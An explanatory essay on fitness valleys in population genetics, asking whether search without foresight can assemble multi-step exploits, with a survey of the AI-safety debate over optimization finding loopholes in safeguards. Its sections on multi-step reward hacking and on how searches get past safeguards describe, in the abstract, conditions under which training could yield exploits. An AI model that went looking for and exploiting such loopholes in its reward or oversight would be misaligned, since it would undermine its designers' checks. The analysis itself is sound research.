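# Fitness valleys and multi-step exploits: can search without foresight find them?

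## What is a fitness valley, and when does an exploit lie behind one?

A fitness valley is a set of variants that lie between a starting variant and a better one but score worse than both. The term comes from population genetics, the mathematical study of how genes spread through populations. Biologists have asked for almost a century how a species gets from a good design to a better one when every halfway version does worse. Any process that improves something by small trials faces the same difficulty, whether it is a program tuning a circuit or a procedure training a neural network. The problem also bears on security, because some attacks gain nothing until several things are in place. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a process without foresight can find such attacks, and population genetics offers a way to make the question precise.

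### Peaks, valleys and plateaus

A fitness landscape assigns a score to every possible variant of something. An organism's score is its fitness, roughly the number of its offspring that survive. A machine-learning system's score is often its reward. Two variants are neighbours if a single change turns one into the other. A local peak is a variant that no single change improves, although a better variant exists further away.

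Two changes are enough to make a valley. Suppose a design has two parts, each of which can take an old form (a or b) or a new form (A or B). The old design, ab, scores 1.00. Changing one part gives Ab or aB, which both score 0.99. Changing both gives AB, which scores 1.10. A search that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements never leaves ab, because either change alone lowers the score by one per cent.

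Changing a to A lowers the score by 0.01 when the other part is b, but raises it by 0.11 when the other part is B. Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of a change depends on the rest of the design, and sign epistasis when a change is harmful in one design and helpful in another. Without epistasis, the two losses would add up and AB would score 0.98, lower than ab.

Sign epistasis does not always block the way. The table varies the two middle scores and leaves the ends alone.

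| Landscape | ab | Ab | aB | AB | Search by single changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.10 | Stops at ab |
| Plateau | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Reaches AB only if it accepts ties, and then by luck |
| One open order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.10 | Makes the B change first, then A |
| Slope | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.10 | Reaches AB in either order |

On a plateau, the intermediates score the same as the start. In the last two landscapes, at least one partial version has an intermediate payoff, meaning a gain in score before the design is complete. In the "one open order" case, A is still harmful on its own, but the search reaches AB because adding B first raises the score and adding A then raises it again. Five parts can be assembled in 120 orders, and one order in which the score never falls is enough. Whether there is a valley also depends on what counts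 as one change. If the searcher can alter both parts in one move, AB is a neighbour of ab and there is no valley to cross.

Real molecules have this structure. Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, give the example of two nucleotides, the units of RNA, that bind to each other. A change to either one breaks the pair, and a matching change to the other repairs it. In the standard model of this case, each single change lowers the organism's fitness by *s* and the double change leaves it unchanged, so the far side of the valley is only as high as the near side. Nelson and Grishin also simulated the evolution of very short proteins. They made 10,000 random single changes to each of 100 evolved sequences of 12 amino acids. In their population of 1,000, about 47 per cent of the changes were strongly harmful, about 28 per cent were nearly neutral,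 and about 0.7 per cent were beneficial. Deep valleys often separated the local peaks. These are toy proteins, but the spread of harmful and beneficial effects agreed well with estimates from real mammalian proteins.

### What an intermediate payoff does

The difficulty of cracking a combination lock depends on whether partly correct codes give any feedback. Suppose a lock has four dials of ten digits each. If it responds only to the full code, a thief faces 10,000 combinations and can expect to try about half of them. Every wrong combination scores the same, so the landscape is a plateau with one spike. If each dial instead clicks at its correct digit, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 40 trials, even though opening the lock still takes the same four digits. The landscape has a valley if the lock sounds an alarm whenever some, but not all, of the digits are right.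 A thief who tried to avoid the alarm would then move away from the code.

Ordinary safes make clicks of this kind, although no locksmith intends them. The physicist Richard Feynman (1985) explained in *Safecracker Meets Safecracker* that the discs inside a safe are never perfectly equal, so if someone presses the handle while turning the wheel, one disc bears more of the force than the others. When the notch on that disc comes under the bolt, there is a tiny click or a slight drop in friction.

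A gene that helps only in combination with another gene is unlikely to spread until the other is common. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), in which gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage to organisms that carry gene A and none to the rest. While only 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent. A new gene's chance of spreading to the whole population is about twice its advantage, so B's chance is about one in a thousand. Once everyone has A, B's chance rises to about one in ten. In Yudkowsky's account, A becomes common first because it is useful by itself.

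A mechanism whose parts all need each other can evolve without crossing a fitness valley, so the finished design is poor evidence about the path to it. *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007) explains how this happens. Gene A spreads because it helps a little, and gene B then spreads because it helps in the presence of A. A modified A arrives that depends on B, then a C that depends on both. Each step is beneficial when it happens, but after enough rounds, removing any single piece breaks the mechanism. DNA and the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins from genetic instructions, are useless without each other today, but RNA almost certainly came before them and did both jobs badly.

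An exploit is a way of scoring well, or of defeating a safeguard, that the designer did not intend. A multi-step exploit requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. By the argument just given, such an exploit lies behind a valley or on a plateau only if no order of adding the steps improves fitness along the way and no simpler version of the attack ever worked. This depends on the fitness landscape, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine it.

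Security engineers call the flat case a "harmless failure", meaning odd behavior that an outsider can cause but that does no damage. A well-known example appears in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Companies used to put a made-up reply address at donotreply.com in their automatic emails, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Neither the companies' use of the address nor ownership of the domain would have leaked anything without the other. The blog post that the dialogue quotes for this story warns that a clever adversary can pile such failures into a "tower of trouble".

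Whoever bought the domain had to see what it was good for first. A system that chooses steps this way, using a model of consequences to work out what they will lead to, is a planner. Blind local search makes small changes without regard to their later use, and keeps or drops them by their present score. Natural selection is the standard example. Many searchers fall somewhere between the two, and a blind process can produce something that plans.

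### Search steps and action steps

The word "step" has two meanings here, and confusing them leads to wrong answers. A search step changes the policy (the rule an agent uses to choose its actions) or the design. An action step is one move that a fixed policy makes within an episode, which is one complete run of the task.

An agent in a corridor, for example, might be ten moves from an unguarded button that gives one point the designer never meant to offer. At each move the agent goes forward with probability *p*; otherwise the episode ends with no points. Its average score is therefore *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.50 that is about 0.00098, or one success in 1,024 episodes. At *p* = 0.51 it is about 0.00119, which is 22 per cent better. The first nine moves earn nothing, but every small increase in *p* raises the average score, so the exploit sits at the top of a slope. The slope is shallow at the start,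 and the search needs well over 100,000 episodes with each policy to reliably tell the two policies apart.

If the agent instead follows a fixed list of ten moves, all wrong at the start, it gains nothing until all ten are corrected. The corridor and the button are the same, but the search now has to cross a plateau ten changes wide. The first agent avoided this plateau because it sometimes did the right thing by chance, which gave it a late reward to learn from. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, relies on such chance successes. It passes the reward back to the earlier actions that led to it, a process called credit assignment.

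An exploit that takes only one action can also lie behind a fitness valley. A login form takes a username and a password in one submission, so the attack is a single action. If the policy stores the two as separate settings and starts with both wrong, the search has to correct both. Suppose the site ignores a submission in which both entries are wrong but penalises one in which exactly one entry is right. Correcting either setting alone then lowers the score, so the exploit lies behind a valley. AI researchers use the term "multi-step reward hacking" when an agent collects unintended reward through a series of actions. "Multi-step" here refers to the number of actions, not to whether the search that trained the agent ever had to accept a lower score.

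### The dispute over optimization without intent

One side in the dispute holds that strong optimization will find whatever false assumption a safeguard rests on, whether or not anything intends harm. In MIRI's dialogue, a security expert imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program might find one. The expert adds that the optimization matters more than the adversary, because any force that systematically selects for certain outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined.

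The numbers in this example are for two extremes, inputs unrelated to the flaw and an attacker who understands it. Blind local search falls between them because it does select, but only on the scores of variants close to its current input. If a nearly right input behaves exactly like one that is far from working, those scores carry no information about where the flaw is, and local search does about as badly as random inputs.

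A forum post, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, tries to strengthen the argument by treating safety assumptions as claims that are either true or false, rather than as barriers to be broken. It argues that a powerful learning system finds out what is true, so if a safety assumption is false, the system's designers would rather have a weaker learner. This conflict does not require the system to be hostile. The post's main evidence is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected populations of insects for low numbers of adults. Some of the populations became more cannibalistic than the controls instead of showing the restrained breeding one might have hoped for, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs.

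Wade's insects show that selection finds solutions nobody asked for, even with no adversary present, but they are weaker evidence about valleys. Cannibalism and slow development come in degrees, and a population with slightly more of either presumably already had slightly fewer adults, so selection could reward each small step. Another example in the same post is closer to a multi-step exploit. Players of a home-made role-playing game discover that bread, garlic and a weak healing potion combine into a huge explosive, which ruins the battles their game master had planned. On the natural reading, none of the three is useful as a weapon alone. But the players, unlike selection, can read the rules and reason about them.

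The other side holds that a search that never looks ahead cannot assemble an attack whose parts bring no benefit on their own. Yudkowsky made much of this case himself, ten years before the security dialogue. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he wrote that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because people make parts in anticipation of other parts and change several at once. Evolution can do neither. One reader objected that blind trials may still be worthwhile if each takes few enough resources, which is a fair point about short gaps but helps much less with long ones.

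The two positions are compatible, and Yudkowsky has held both. In a 2018 comment reproduced in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), he accepts that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by many small corrections, is neutral. He still expects it to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns. These are odd inputs on which the network fails, and a powerful intelligence could find and exploit them. *AI safety mindset*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, likewise compares the strain of designing a smarter-than-human AI to that of cryptography against an intelligent opponent.

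Several critics reject the comparison with an adversary altogether. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that systems in training do not face adversaries to the extent that computer systems do. Pope adds that most fields get by without a security mindset, including child-rearing, which he considers a closer analogue to training AI. A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), apparently the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, takes a middle position. He argues that safety checks need very low failure rates because a chance failure could produce an adversary, but that nothing is working against the checks before then. Another commenter replied that the problem is "loophole-finding optimization" in general, and that adversaries are only a likely product of it.

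Much of this exchange is about intent, which is separate from foresight. Bacteria evolving under an antibiotic work against the doctor's purpose, but they cannot plan. The role-players can plan, though they mean their game master no harm. A searcher that plans may still find an exploit behind a valley even if it isn't an adversary, and an adversary that can only make small changes and check the score is less likely to find one.

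### What the answer depends on

How far blind search gets depends first on the number of missing steps, meaning the changes that must occur together before any of them brings a benefit. Each additional silent dial on the lock multiplies the work by ten. The total number of steps matters much less. If the four dials click in pairs, the thief needs at most 200 trials. There can also be fewer missing steps than the designer believes. MIRI's security expert considers a password file protected by seven keys hidden in different places, and points out that an intruder who has obtained the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, so the other five add very little protection.

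The depth of the valley also matters. If a variant has a fitness of 0.99 against the usual 1.00, its line of descendants will on average still be at 90 per cent of its original size after ten generations. At a fitness of 0.50, only about 0.1 per cent will remain. A shallow valley therefore leaves time for the second change to arise among the few carriers of the first, a process geneticists call stochastic tunneling. On a plateau, the first change does not lower fitness, but selection gives the search no direction.

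How hard the search is also depends on what the searcher knows. A thief who suspects that the owner used a birthday has 366 codes to try instead of 10,000, even on a silent lock. A thief who has seen the code written down needs only one attempt, whether three correct digits would produce a click, silence or an alarm.

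## How does a population cross a valley without foresight, and how long does it take?

A population can cross a fitness valley by luck if the second mutation arises before selection has removed the first. Population geneticists can calculate how often this happens from the population size, the mutation rate, how much the first mutation reduces fitness on its own, and how much the two mutations together increase it.

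### Where the theory came from

The geneticist Sewall Wright described evolution as movement over a landscape of many peaks in 1932, and his "shifting balance" theory was an early account of how a species gets from one peak to another. Wright pictured a species as many small groups that exchange few migrants. Chance can outweigh selection in a small group, so one group may drift down into a valley and come up on a higher peak, and its descendants then spread to the other groups. However, Bitbol and Schwab (2014) found in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* that splitting up an asexual population speeds up the crossing significantly only if the intermediate genotype can take over each isolated group by chance.

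The matching RNA nucleotides are an example of the standard two-mutation valley. According to Nelson and Grishin, the geneticist Motoo Kimura was the first to study this kind of valley. *The role of compensatory neutral mutations in molecular evolution* (Kimura, 1985) covers the version in which the finished pair is no better than the original, so only chance can spread it. This fitted Kimura's "neutral theory", which attributes most molecular evolution to mutation and chance. He returned to the subject in *Recent development of the neutral theory viewed from the Wrightian tradition* (Kimura, 1991).

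The word "tunneling" comes from work on cancer. A healthy cell has two copies of each tumor suppressor gene. If one copy can do the job alone, losing the other changes nothing, but a cell that loses both may multiply faster than its neighbors. Natalia Komarova and colleagues modeled this in *Mutation-selection networks of cancer initiation* (2003). In their model, the cells at risk in a small compartment of tissue are nearly always all the same type, and "stochastic tunnels" occasionally connect one such state to another. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, numbered the cell types 0, 1 and 2 by their number of mutations. A tunnel takes the population from all type 0 to all type 2 without it ever being all type 1.

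In 2005, Daniel Weinreich and Lin Chao applied the idea to natural populations. They studied clearly harmful intermediates and argued that large populations probably escape from local peaks quickly. Weissman, Desai and colleagues gave the full treatment in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (2009). Their formulas cover any number of mutations and any loss of fitness in the intermediates, and include most of the earlier results as special cases.

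### Two ways across

In the two-mutation version of the model, *N* individuals reproduce asexually. The original type has fitness 1, the single mutant 1 − δ and the double mutant 1 + *s*. The chance that a birth adds the next mutation is μ. If δ is zero, the single mutant is neutral and the landscape has a plateau rather than a valley.

Individuals of equal fitness leave different numbers of offspring by chance, so the share of each type in the population changes randomly from one generation to the next. Geneticists call this random drift. A mutation reaches fixation when the descendants of one mutant have replaced the rest of the population.

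In sequential fixation, a single mutant appears and drift carries its descendants to fixation. If the mutation is harmful, this lowers the fitness of the whole population by δ. Every individual is then one mutation away from the full combination, so eventually a double mutant arises whose descendants take over.

The first stage is easy only in small populations. A neutral mutant reaches fixation with probability 1/*N*, because each of the *N* individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of the future population. A harmful mutant's probability drops steeply once *N* exceeds about 1/δ, where δ is its fitness disadvantage. If δ is 0.01 and *N* is 1,000, the probability is about one in 2 million, compared with one in 1,000 for a neutral mutant.

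In stochastic tunneling, the single mutants never take over the population. A single mutant founds a small lineage that would normally die out, but before it does, one of its members acquires the second mutation. If the double mutant's lineage survives its first few generations, it replaces both the original type and the single mutants. Until then, nearly the whole population stays on the old peak, so its average fitness hardly falls.

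### How likely a mutant is to succeed

Even a beneficial mutation usually disappears, because its first carrier may by chance leave no offspring. In the model of Weissman and colleagues, its probability of surviving is about equal to its advantage, *s*, so a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage is lost about nine times out of ten. (Yudkowsky's example uses twice the advantage, which comes from a slightly different model of reproduction, but a factor of two does not matter for orders of magnitude.) A birth in the family of a single mutant therefore leads to a successful double mutant with probability μs.

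Weissman and colleagues use a rough argument to estimate how many births the family will have, then confirm it with a formal derivation. A neutral family lasts longer than *T* generations with probability of about 1/T, and if it does, it has grown to about *T* members. These figures are consistent with a neutral mutant leaving one descendant on average, because a 1/T chance of having *T* members averages out at one. A family of about *T* members over about *T* generations has around T² births.

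Success becomes likely when T² × μs reaches one, at T = 1/√(μs). The probability that a family lasts that long is √(μs), so this is also the approximate probability that a neutral single mutant succeeds. Shorter-lived families are far more common but contribute less, because the number of births rises as T² while the chance of lasting that long falls only as 1/T.

With a mutation rate of 10^-7 and a final benefit of 0.1, for instance, μs is 10^-8. About one family in 10,000 survives for 10,000 generations and reaches some 10,000 members. Such a family has about 100 million births, which produce about ten double mutants, of which one can be expected to survive. The first mutation gives no member of the family an advantage, but the family is large enough, for long enough, to make a one-in-100-million event likely.

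While a family carrying a harmful mutation is small, chance dominates and the family behaves like a neutral one, but it almost never grows much beyond 1/δ members. With δ = 0.01, one family in 100 reaches about 100 members and produces some 10,000 births. In general, a family reaches that size with probability δ and produces about 1/δ² births, so the probability of success is δ × μs/δ², or μs/δ. In the example, that is one in a million.

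Averaging gives the same result. A family that shrinks by 1 per cent per generation has, on average, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 members over its existence, so the second mutation has 100 chances to occur instead of one. Tunneling is therefore about 100 times faster than waiting for a newborn that has both mutations at once. This advantage is 1/δ, so it shrinks as the valley gets deeper and disappears if the single mutant cannot reproduce at all, because both mutations then have to occur together.

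The full formula for two mutations joins the neutral and the harmful case:

p ≈ (−δ + √(δ² + 4μs)) / 2

Here *p* is the probability that a single mutant succeeds. It is close to √(μs) when δ is much smaller than 2√(μs), and close to μs/δ when δ is much larger. In the example, a fitness disadvantage well below 0.0001 makes practically no difference. This is a looser standard for neutrality than the usual one in population genetics, where selection in a population of a million can act against a disadvantage of a few parts in a million. So a mutation can be too harmful to have much chance of fixation and still work as well as a neutral one for tunneling, because the second mutation arrives before the disadvantage has had time to matter.

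If the single mutant instead has an advantage smaller than √(μs), the double mutant arises before that advantage has much effect, and the crossing takes about as long as on a plateau. An intermediate advantage therefore has to reach a minimum size, about one part in 10,000 in the example, before it helps the search.

### How long the wait is

The population produces Nμ new single mutants per generation, and a fraction *p* of them succeed. The average wait until the first successful one appears is therefore

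wait ≈ 1 / (Nμp)

With a million individuals and the mutation rate of 10^-7 used above, a new single mutant appears every ten generations. If the intermediate is neutral, *p* is 10^-4 and the wait is about 10^5 generations. If the intermediate lowers fitness by 0.01, *p* is 10^-6 and the wait is 10^7 generations. A mutation that gives the same benefit of 0.1 by itself would take about 100 generations to get started.

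Nearly all the time passes before the successful family is founded. After that, a neutral family drifts for about 7,000 generations before it produces the successful double mutant, and a harmful one drifts for about 100.

For more than two mutations, Weissman and colleagues apply the same argument repeatedly. The last mutant succeeds with probability *s*. The one before it needs a birth that both adds a mutation and leads to success, so its own probability follows from putting the next mutant's probability of success in place of *s*. Repeating this back to the first mutant gives, for a combination of *K* mutations:

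- with nearly neutral intermediates, p ≈ s^(1/2^(K−1)) × μ^(1 − 1/2^(K−1)), which is √(μs) for two mutations and √(μ√(μs)) for three;
- with clearly harmful intermediates of equal cost, p ≈ s × (μ/δ)^(K−1).

The table gives the average waits for the same population. The times in brackets are for a microbe that divides once an hour.

| Mutations needed | Neutral intermediates | Intermediates that cost 0.01 |
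|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 generations (4 days) | 100 generations (4 days) |
| 2 | 10^5 (11 years) | 10^7 (1,100 years) |
| 3 | 3 × 10^6 (360 years) | 10^12 (110 million years) |

Each further harmful step multiplies the wait by δ/μ, which is 10^5 here, while going from two neutral steps to three multiplies it by only about 30. The neutral increase is smaller because a neutral family can, by luck, grow large enough to partly make up for a longer path. With a third mutation still missing, the family has to grow about 30 times larger, which is about 30 times less likely, but it then produces about 1,000 times as many births. A harmful family cannot grow large enough to do this. It averages about 100 births however many mutations are missing, so each further step has the same small chance of success.

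### Small populations and very large ones

These formulas assume that single mutants remain a small part of the population. For a neutral intermediate, this requires *N* to be well above 1/p, which is 10,000 for two mutations and about 316,000 for three. A population of a million is only about three times the second figure, so the estimate of 3 × 10^6 generations is near the limit of where the formula applies. For an intermediate with a fitness disadvantage δ of 0.01, the threshold is roughly (1/δ) × ln(δ²/(μs)), or about 920 individuals, which is far below a million.

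With four neutral steps, the threshold rises to about 1.8 million and the population is too small. One neutral mutation then probably reaches fixation first, which takes about 1/μ, or 10^7, generations whatever the population size, and the population tunnels through the remaining three steps in another 3 × 10^6. A fifth neutral step would add about 10^7 generations more. Lengthening a plateau therefore eventually adds to the crossing time, while lengthening a valley multiplies it as long as the population is large enough for selection to act against the intermediates. These times are optimistic because they leave out mutations that undo earlier ones. For two mutations, Weissman and colleagues estimate that equally frequent reversals would roughly double the time for sequential fixation. Reversals would cause a greater delay on a long plateau, because selection there does not favor steps toward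 the benefit over steps away from it.

The next table shows how population size affects valley crossing. It applies the formulas of Weissman and colleagues to two mutations, with the same mutation rate and benefit as before.

| Population | Neutral intermediate | Intermediate that costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^7 generations | 1.8 × 10^7 generations |
| 1,000 | 10^7 | about 10^10 |
| 1 million | 10^5 | 10^7 |
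| 100 million | 4,000 | 10^5 |

A population of 100 crosses the valley almost as fast as a population of a million, though by sequential fixation. A 1 per cent disadvantage hardly affects the chance of fixation in so small a population. A population of 1,000 takes hundreds of times longer than either, because it is large enough for selection to keep the harmful mutation from fixing but too small to produce many single mutants. The plateau has no such slowdown at intermediate sizes, because single mutants there have no disadvantage for selection to act on.

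In the largest population of the table, new single mutants appear ten times per generation, and many families exist side by side. Their total number then grows predictably, and only the timing of the first successful double mutant is left to chance. Still larger populations do not have to wait for one. Jain and Krug, in *Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, use the ratio ln N/|ln μ| to measure how many mutations away from its main type a population can maintain variants. For a million individuals and a mutation rate of 10^-7, the ratio is 0.86, so even some single mutants are missing at any given moment. The ratio reaches two only at 10^14 individuals.

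Jain and Krug studied landscapes on which every variant has a random fitness. With 15 sites that can each take two forms, there are 32,768 variants, of which 2,048 on average are local peaks. A population of limited size first climbs predictably to the best variant within its reach, then stays there until it tunnels or a double mutation occurs. The distance it can travel without luck grows only with the logarithm of its size, so adding individuals extends its reach slowly.

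Crossing times vary widely around the averages in the tables. In *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition in a stochastic population*, Bovier, Coquille and Smadi (2018) proved that, in a model where the population can grow and shrink, the crossing time follows an exponential distribution when mutations are rare enough. This distribution is memoryless, so a population that has waited a million generations is no closer to crossing than one that has just started. If the average is 10^7 generations, about 1 per cent of populations will cross within the first 10^5 and about 37 per cent will still be waiting after 10^7. For anyone relying on a valley as a barrier, the early tail therefore matters as well as the average. The paper also describes the case where mutations are so rare that the population dies out before crossing.

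### When an easier gain is available

So far, crossing the valley has been the population's only route to higher fitness. In practice, some other mutation will often be beneficial by itself, and if it spreads first, it may prevent the crossing. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) models a population that can acquire either a single mutation with an immediate advantage or a pair of mutations with a larger advantage but a harmful or neutral intermediate. Any mixture of the two is strongly harmful, so only one can take over the population. Ochs and Desai derived the probability that the pair does so and compared it with simulations, using 1,000 runs for each set of parameter values.

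Populations of intermediate size were the "greediest", meaning the most likely to take the immediate gain even when it led to a dead end. Both smaller and larger populations crossed the valley more often.

Population size can strongly affect the outcome. Suppose the simple mutation has an advantage of 0.01, the pair has an advantage of 0.1, and the intermediate has a disadvantage of 0.01, with all mutation rates at 10^-7. By the formulas of Ochs and Desai, the pair wins about 36 per cent of the time in a population of ten, 11 per cent in a population of 100, and roughly 0.03 per cent in a population of a million. Its chance rises again in larger populations and reaches 50 per cent at about 3 billion.

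Small populations cross valleys more often because selection is weak in them. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage is then only slightly more likely to fix than one with a 1 per cent disadvantage, so the harmful intermediate has a fair chance of fixing first. Small populations are still slow, though, and in the population of ten either outcome takes millions of generations. Weak selection also allows the fixation of harmful mutations that do not lead to higher fitness.

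In large populations the explanation is different. The simple mutation takes time to spread, more than 1,000 generations in the example, and the original type keeps producing single mutants while it is being replaced. In a population of 3 billion, there are about 33,000 of these single mutants at any moment, enough to give a successful double mutant about a 50% chance of arising before the original type is gone. The double mutant then overtakes the simple mutant because its advantage is larger.

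Ochs and Desai call this evolutionary "foresight" (their quotation marks), but nothing in the population favors the intermediate because of what it may lead to. Large populations keep more variants alive at once, and some happen to be on the way to something better. Such variants quickly become rarer as the path gets longer. The population size at which a two-mutation path becomes competitive grows roughly as 1/μ², and each further mutation multiplies it by about 1/μ (less when the intermediates are only mildly harmful). Ochs and Desai note that their approximation would need unrealistically large populations for any sizable number of intermediates.

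### What the model assumes

Weissman and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations with two and three mutations, averaging 500 runs for each set of values. The formulas agreed very well with the simulations except at the borders between regimes, where they could be off by about 30 per cent. The simulations confirm the mathematics, but they share the theory's assumptions and so cannot show how often those assumptions hold in natural landscapes.

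The formulas assume asexual reproduction, so both mutations have to arise in the same line of descent. Recombination changes the calculation because it brings together mutations from two parents. A varying environment also changes it, because the formulas hold every fitness value constant for the whole wait, even if that is 10^12 generations.

In the model, the mutations must also occur in one particular order, and every other mutation is a dead end. If any order works, there are 2 paths for two mutations, 6 for three and 120 for five. When the intermediates are equally harmful, the rates of the paths add up, so three mutations arise six times faster in any order than in a fixed one. The wait in the example is still more than 10^11 generations. When the intermediates are neutral, the gain is about fourfold, because the paths share the same lucky families.

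*The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2009) examines how deep a valley can be before crossing it with mutations in any order takes longer than crossing a plateau in a single fixed order. It assumes mutations are so rare that each one reaches fixation or disappears before the next arises. For a large population, the limit is a fixed value of N × δ, the population size times the depth of the valley. Solving the paper's equation for five mutations gives about 4.1, so in a population of 1,000 the 120 possible orders make up for a fitness disadvantage of only about 0.4 per cent.

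The number of beneficial combinations may matter more. The waits in the tables are for one particular combination, but a real organism may have many that would help. If 1,000 different second mutations would each form a beneficial pair with the same harmful first mutation, the wait falls by a factor of 1,000, from 10^7 generations to 10^4. If the first mutation is neutral, the wait falls only by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. There are also many more possible pairs than single mutations. If 1,000 sites can each change in one way, there are 1,000 possible single mutants and 499,500 double mutants.

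Weissman and colleagues therefore think it plausible that a large population near a local peak, where few or no single mutations still help, often improves through pairs of mutations. They cite Shih and colleagues (2007), who reported simultaneous changes in influenza A at the sites of a surface protein that antibodies recognize. This pattern is consistent with crossing a valley but is only weak evidence for it, because two changes that spread at the same time may each have been useful alone. Weissman and colleagues also note that the number of beneficial pairs or triples in a typical genome is largely unknown. Without that number, we can use the theory to estimate how long a particular crossing should take, but not how common crossings are.

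## What helps blind search get across a valley or around it?

The waiting times so far apply to an asexual population that lives in one group in a constant environment. In the running example, a million individuals with a mutation rate of 10^-7 take about 10^7 generations to cross a valley 1 per cent deep and reach a variant 10 per cent better than the start. Few natural populations meet all three conditions, and relaxing them can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude or make the crossing practically impossible. A population may also avoid the valley if a change to another part of the design opens an uphill route around it.

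### Recombination

Recombination mixes the genes of two parents, so an offspring can inherit one mutation from each. Some search algorithms copy this with a step called crossover. But recombination can also separate the two mutations again. The first carrier of both lives among individuals that carry neither, and if it mates with one of them, their offspring may inherit only one mutation.

*The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) shows that whether recombination speeds up or slows down the crossing depends mainly on its rate *r* between the two genes, which is zero in an asexual population and 0.5 for genes on separate chromosomes. Selection multiplies double mutants at a rate *s*, while recombination breaks them up at a rate *r*. A new double mutant's lineage therefore survives with a probability of about *s* − *r*, and eventually dies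 out if *r* exceeds *s*. Recombination also produces double mutants in proportion to *r*, so the rate of crossing is roughly proportional to *r*(*s* − *r*), which is largest at *r* = *s*/2.

Recombination helps only a little on a plateau. In one example with 100,000 individuals and practically neutral intermediates, the best recombination rate only halved the wait. In a population of 100 million, with a final benefit of 0.05 and a valley 0.005 per cent deep, the best rate made the crossing about 20 times faster than in an asexual population, but frequent recombination made it about 200 times slower.

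When *r* is well above *s*, recombination breaks up double mutants so quickly that selection acts on each mutation separately. Mutation A confers an advantage of *s* with B and a disadvantage of δ without it, so it is beneficial on average only if more than about δ/*s* of the population carries B. In the example, this threshold is 0.1 per cent, or 100,000 individuals, and both mutations have to drift up to it against selection. The wait then grows roughly as e^(*N*δ²/*s*). The exponent is 5 in the example but would be 50 with ten times as many individuals, making the wait more than 10^19 times longer. Larger populations usually cross valleys faster, but here the larger population practically never crosses. In 1931, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane analyzed the limiting case of an infinite population, in which enough recombination makes crossing impossible.

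In the running example the exponent is about 1,000, so if the two genes are on separate chromosomes, a sexual population would effectively never cross a valley that an asexual one crosses in 10^7 generations. Even the best recombination rate would shorten the wait by a factor of only a few. Frequent recombination makes little difference if the single mutants are nearly neutral, and any recombination slows the crossing if their fitness disadvantage is more than half of the final benefit. Weissman and colleagues note that recombination may still increase the total number of crossings, because asexual populations rarely cross the deep valleys that it blocks.

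### Division into small groups

Dividing a large population into small groups lets many groups attempt sequential fixation at once. In the running example, an undivided population of 1,000 takes about 10 billion generations to cross the valley. A population of 100 takes about 18 million, and the fastest of ten such groups would take 2 to 3 million on average. If migrants then carried the double mutant to the other groups, the divided population would cross thousands of times faster than the undivided one.

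Dividing a population into groups speeds up valley crossing most when the groups exchange migrants at the right rate. If migration is too frequent, migrants from the old peak will replace a group that has fixed the harmful intermediate before it can acquire the second mutation. If migration is too rare, the finished combination cannot spread between groups, so the whole population takes as long as its slowest group. Bitbol and Schwab simulated a population divided into seven groups. At the best migration rate, it crossed 6.54 times faster than a single isolated group, close to the theoretical limit of seven, and 3.47 times faster than an undivided population of the same total size. In this example, the upper end of the range of favorable migration rates was 359 times the lower end. Dividing the population further increases the possible gain but narrows this range.

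Splitting a population into groups loses its advantage when the groups are large enough to cross a valley by tunneling. Tunneling time is inversely proportional to population size, so each of ten groups takes ten times as long as the undivided population, which cancels the benefit of having ten attempts. For *E. coli* in a 96-well laboratory plate, Bitbol and Schwab calculated best-case speed-ups of 18 times or more for a class of valleys, but the crossings would still take much longer than a typical experiment.

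They also suggest that dividing the population has a second benefit, which their model leaves out. It can protect some groups from an easier beneficial mutation that spreads elsewhere, giving them longer to find a better combination. That would help with the dead ends that Ochs and Desai studied.

Experiments on divided populations have given mixed results. *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2026) reports faster evolution in connected groups of bacteria, contrary to the conventional view that the pattern of connections matters little and that migration tends to slow adaptation. Ordinary beneficial mutations could also explain the faster adaptation, so it is not enough to show that the bacteria crossed a valley.

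### Changing selection

A variant that is harmful in one environment may be neutral or useful in another. Suppose the environment in the running example alternates between the usual one, where the intermediate is 1 per cent less fit, and another where it is 1 per cent fitter. If the switch happens every few generations, the two effects cancel out and the valley becomes a plateau, which takes 10^5 generations to cross instead of 10^7. If each phase lasts several thousand generations, the intermediate can spread through the whole population while it is useful. A successful double mutant appears about 100 generations later.

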